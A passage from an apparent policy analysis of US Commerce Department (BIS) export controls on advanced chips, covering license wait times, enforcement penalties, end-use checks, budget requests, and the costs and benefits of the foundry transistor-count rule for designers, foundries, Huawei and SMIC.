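Her argument blaming Kessler for slow licensing was weaker, because nearly all of the increase in waiting times came before he took office. The average wait was 38 days in 2023, the year she used for comparison, and 62 days in 2025, but BIS reports that it had already reached 60 days in 2024. Chip companies may have waited longer than average. The Semiconductor Industry Association found that its members waited 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licenses to ship chips to allies such as Canada and Japan.

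Warren also cited a Reuters report that BIS had held off adding more than 100 companies to the Entity List after officials identified them as security risks. If any of these companies order chips, their absence from the list could matter more to foundries than the licensing delays do, because a foundry cannot screen for names that BIS has not published.

BIS's administrative penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, but $95 million of the 2025 total came from one case, against the design software company Cadence. Indictments also rose, from 112 to 162. BIS polices far more than chips. The first ten convictions it lists for fiscal year 2025 include cases about guns for Mexico, aircraft parts for Venezuela and a stolen vehicle operation, but none about semiconductors.

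BIS also completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries. In these checks, officials typically visit a buyer to see whether the goods are where they should be. Only 54 were done before BIS decided on a license. Officers stationed abroad did about 88% of the checks, and there were only 11 of them in 2025, according to an amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee. That would be nearly 150 checks per officer in a year. A visit after delivery can reveal that dies are missing, but by then they may already be in China.

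BIS asked Congress for $450 million for 2027, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq. Kessler wants $301 million of that for enforcement, compared with $11.7 million more for licensing experts. Extra agents could uncover more front companies, but licensing staff handle the license applications that result from the foundry rule, and BIS has been losing those staff.

The maximum fine is about $374,000 per violation or twice the transaction's value, whichever is greater. Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* reported that David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, has said this is too low to deter companies. His claim is doubtful for TSMC, which faces a possible $1 billion penalty, but a front company with few assets can close instead of paying.

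Foundries also need someone at BIS to ask about unusual orders. CSIS's *Management Matters* accuses BIS's leaders of telling staff not to keep in contact with industry, cutting back compliance training and leaving its technical advisory committees inactive. BIS reports that its exporter help desk answered 35,516 calls and emails in fiscal year 2025, about 4,800 more than the year before. Both accounts can be true, since a help desk answers questions about existing rules and the committees advise on how to write better ones.

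### What the checks cost designers and chipmakers

BIS expected the foundry rule to add 375 license applications a year, about 1.2% of the 30,500 it processed in 2025. The burden falls mainly on small designers that BIS has not approved. A start-up may have only one chip to cover the cost of export lawyers, which a large company can spread over many products.

A 62-day wait need not delay that chip by two months, because the license covers the shipment and the foundry can apply while it is still making the wafers, which takes longer than 62 days. The greater danger for the designer is committing money to wafers and then being unable to receive them because BIS refuses the license or doesn't answer in time. Designers in the five countries that BIS singled out in November 2026 now face this risk even for small chips. BIS has not published country-by-country evidence for its choice, as Bureaucracy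 Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out.

Foundries and OSATs pay for the paperwork and may lose orders, which particularly worries Samsung and the Korean packaging companies. The rule also helps them, because a transistor count, though tedious, is easier to defend in an investigation than a guess about a customer's honesty.

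Opponents of strict licensing warn that customers will buy elsewhere. A businessman quoted by MarineLink, speaking about American exports in general, said that Chinese companies were making deals with other suppliers while US license applications waited. The longer the delay lasted, he said, "the more market share we're going to lose." The argument is weaker for the most advanced chips, because TSMC and Samsung are under the same US rules and SMIC is slower and has lower yields. It is stronger for chips near the 16-nanometer limit, which are easier for a Chinese foundry to make.

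Sending Chinese customers to SMIC could slow Huawei down for a while. Patel and colleagues argue that SMIC has more capacity for AI processors because Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo have their chips made at TSMC. If those orders moved to SMIC, they would compete with Huawei's for the same production lines. The effect would be small as long as memory supply limits Huawei's output more than SMIC's capacity does. Over several years, the extra revenue and experience would help SMIC improve.

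### The reply from supporters of the checks

Supporters can reply that companies already carry much of this burden. If many were still applying the worldwide license requirement, as Moolenaar believed, enforcing it would mainly have burdened those that were not. This was a fair answer to foundries in August 2026, but it does not address the position of a Malaysian designer that lost the transistor test in November.

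Warren argues in her July letter for the Senate Banking Committee that the checks make it "much more difficult" for a company like Huawei to divert chips. The transistor estimates for the Ascend dies support her claim, though Huawei could still evade the checks by using a vetted designer as a front or splitting its design into small packages.

Supporters can also argue that a few hundred license applications a year are a small burden compared with the harm from a single failure like Sophgo, even if the checks prevent only one such case in a decade. Sophgo's orders came to about $500 million and may have supplied the logic for two years of Huawei's AI processors.

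This argument is much weaker for the small chips that the Semiconductor Industry Association wanted to exempt, which have fewer than 10 billion transistors and no means of linking dies. At the density of SMIC's best process, such a chip has less than 90 square millimeters of logic. Huawei would need at least five of them, in separate packages, to match the number of transistors in one Ascend 950 die. BIS could let the maker of a camera chip skip the license application without giving Huawei much it could use.
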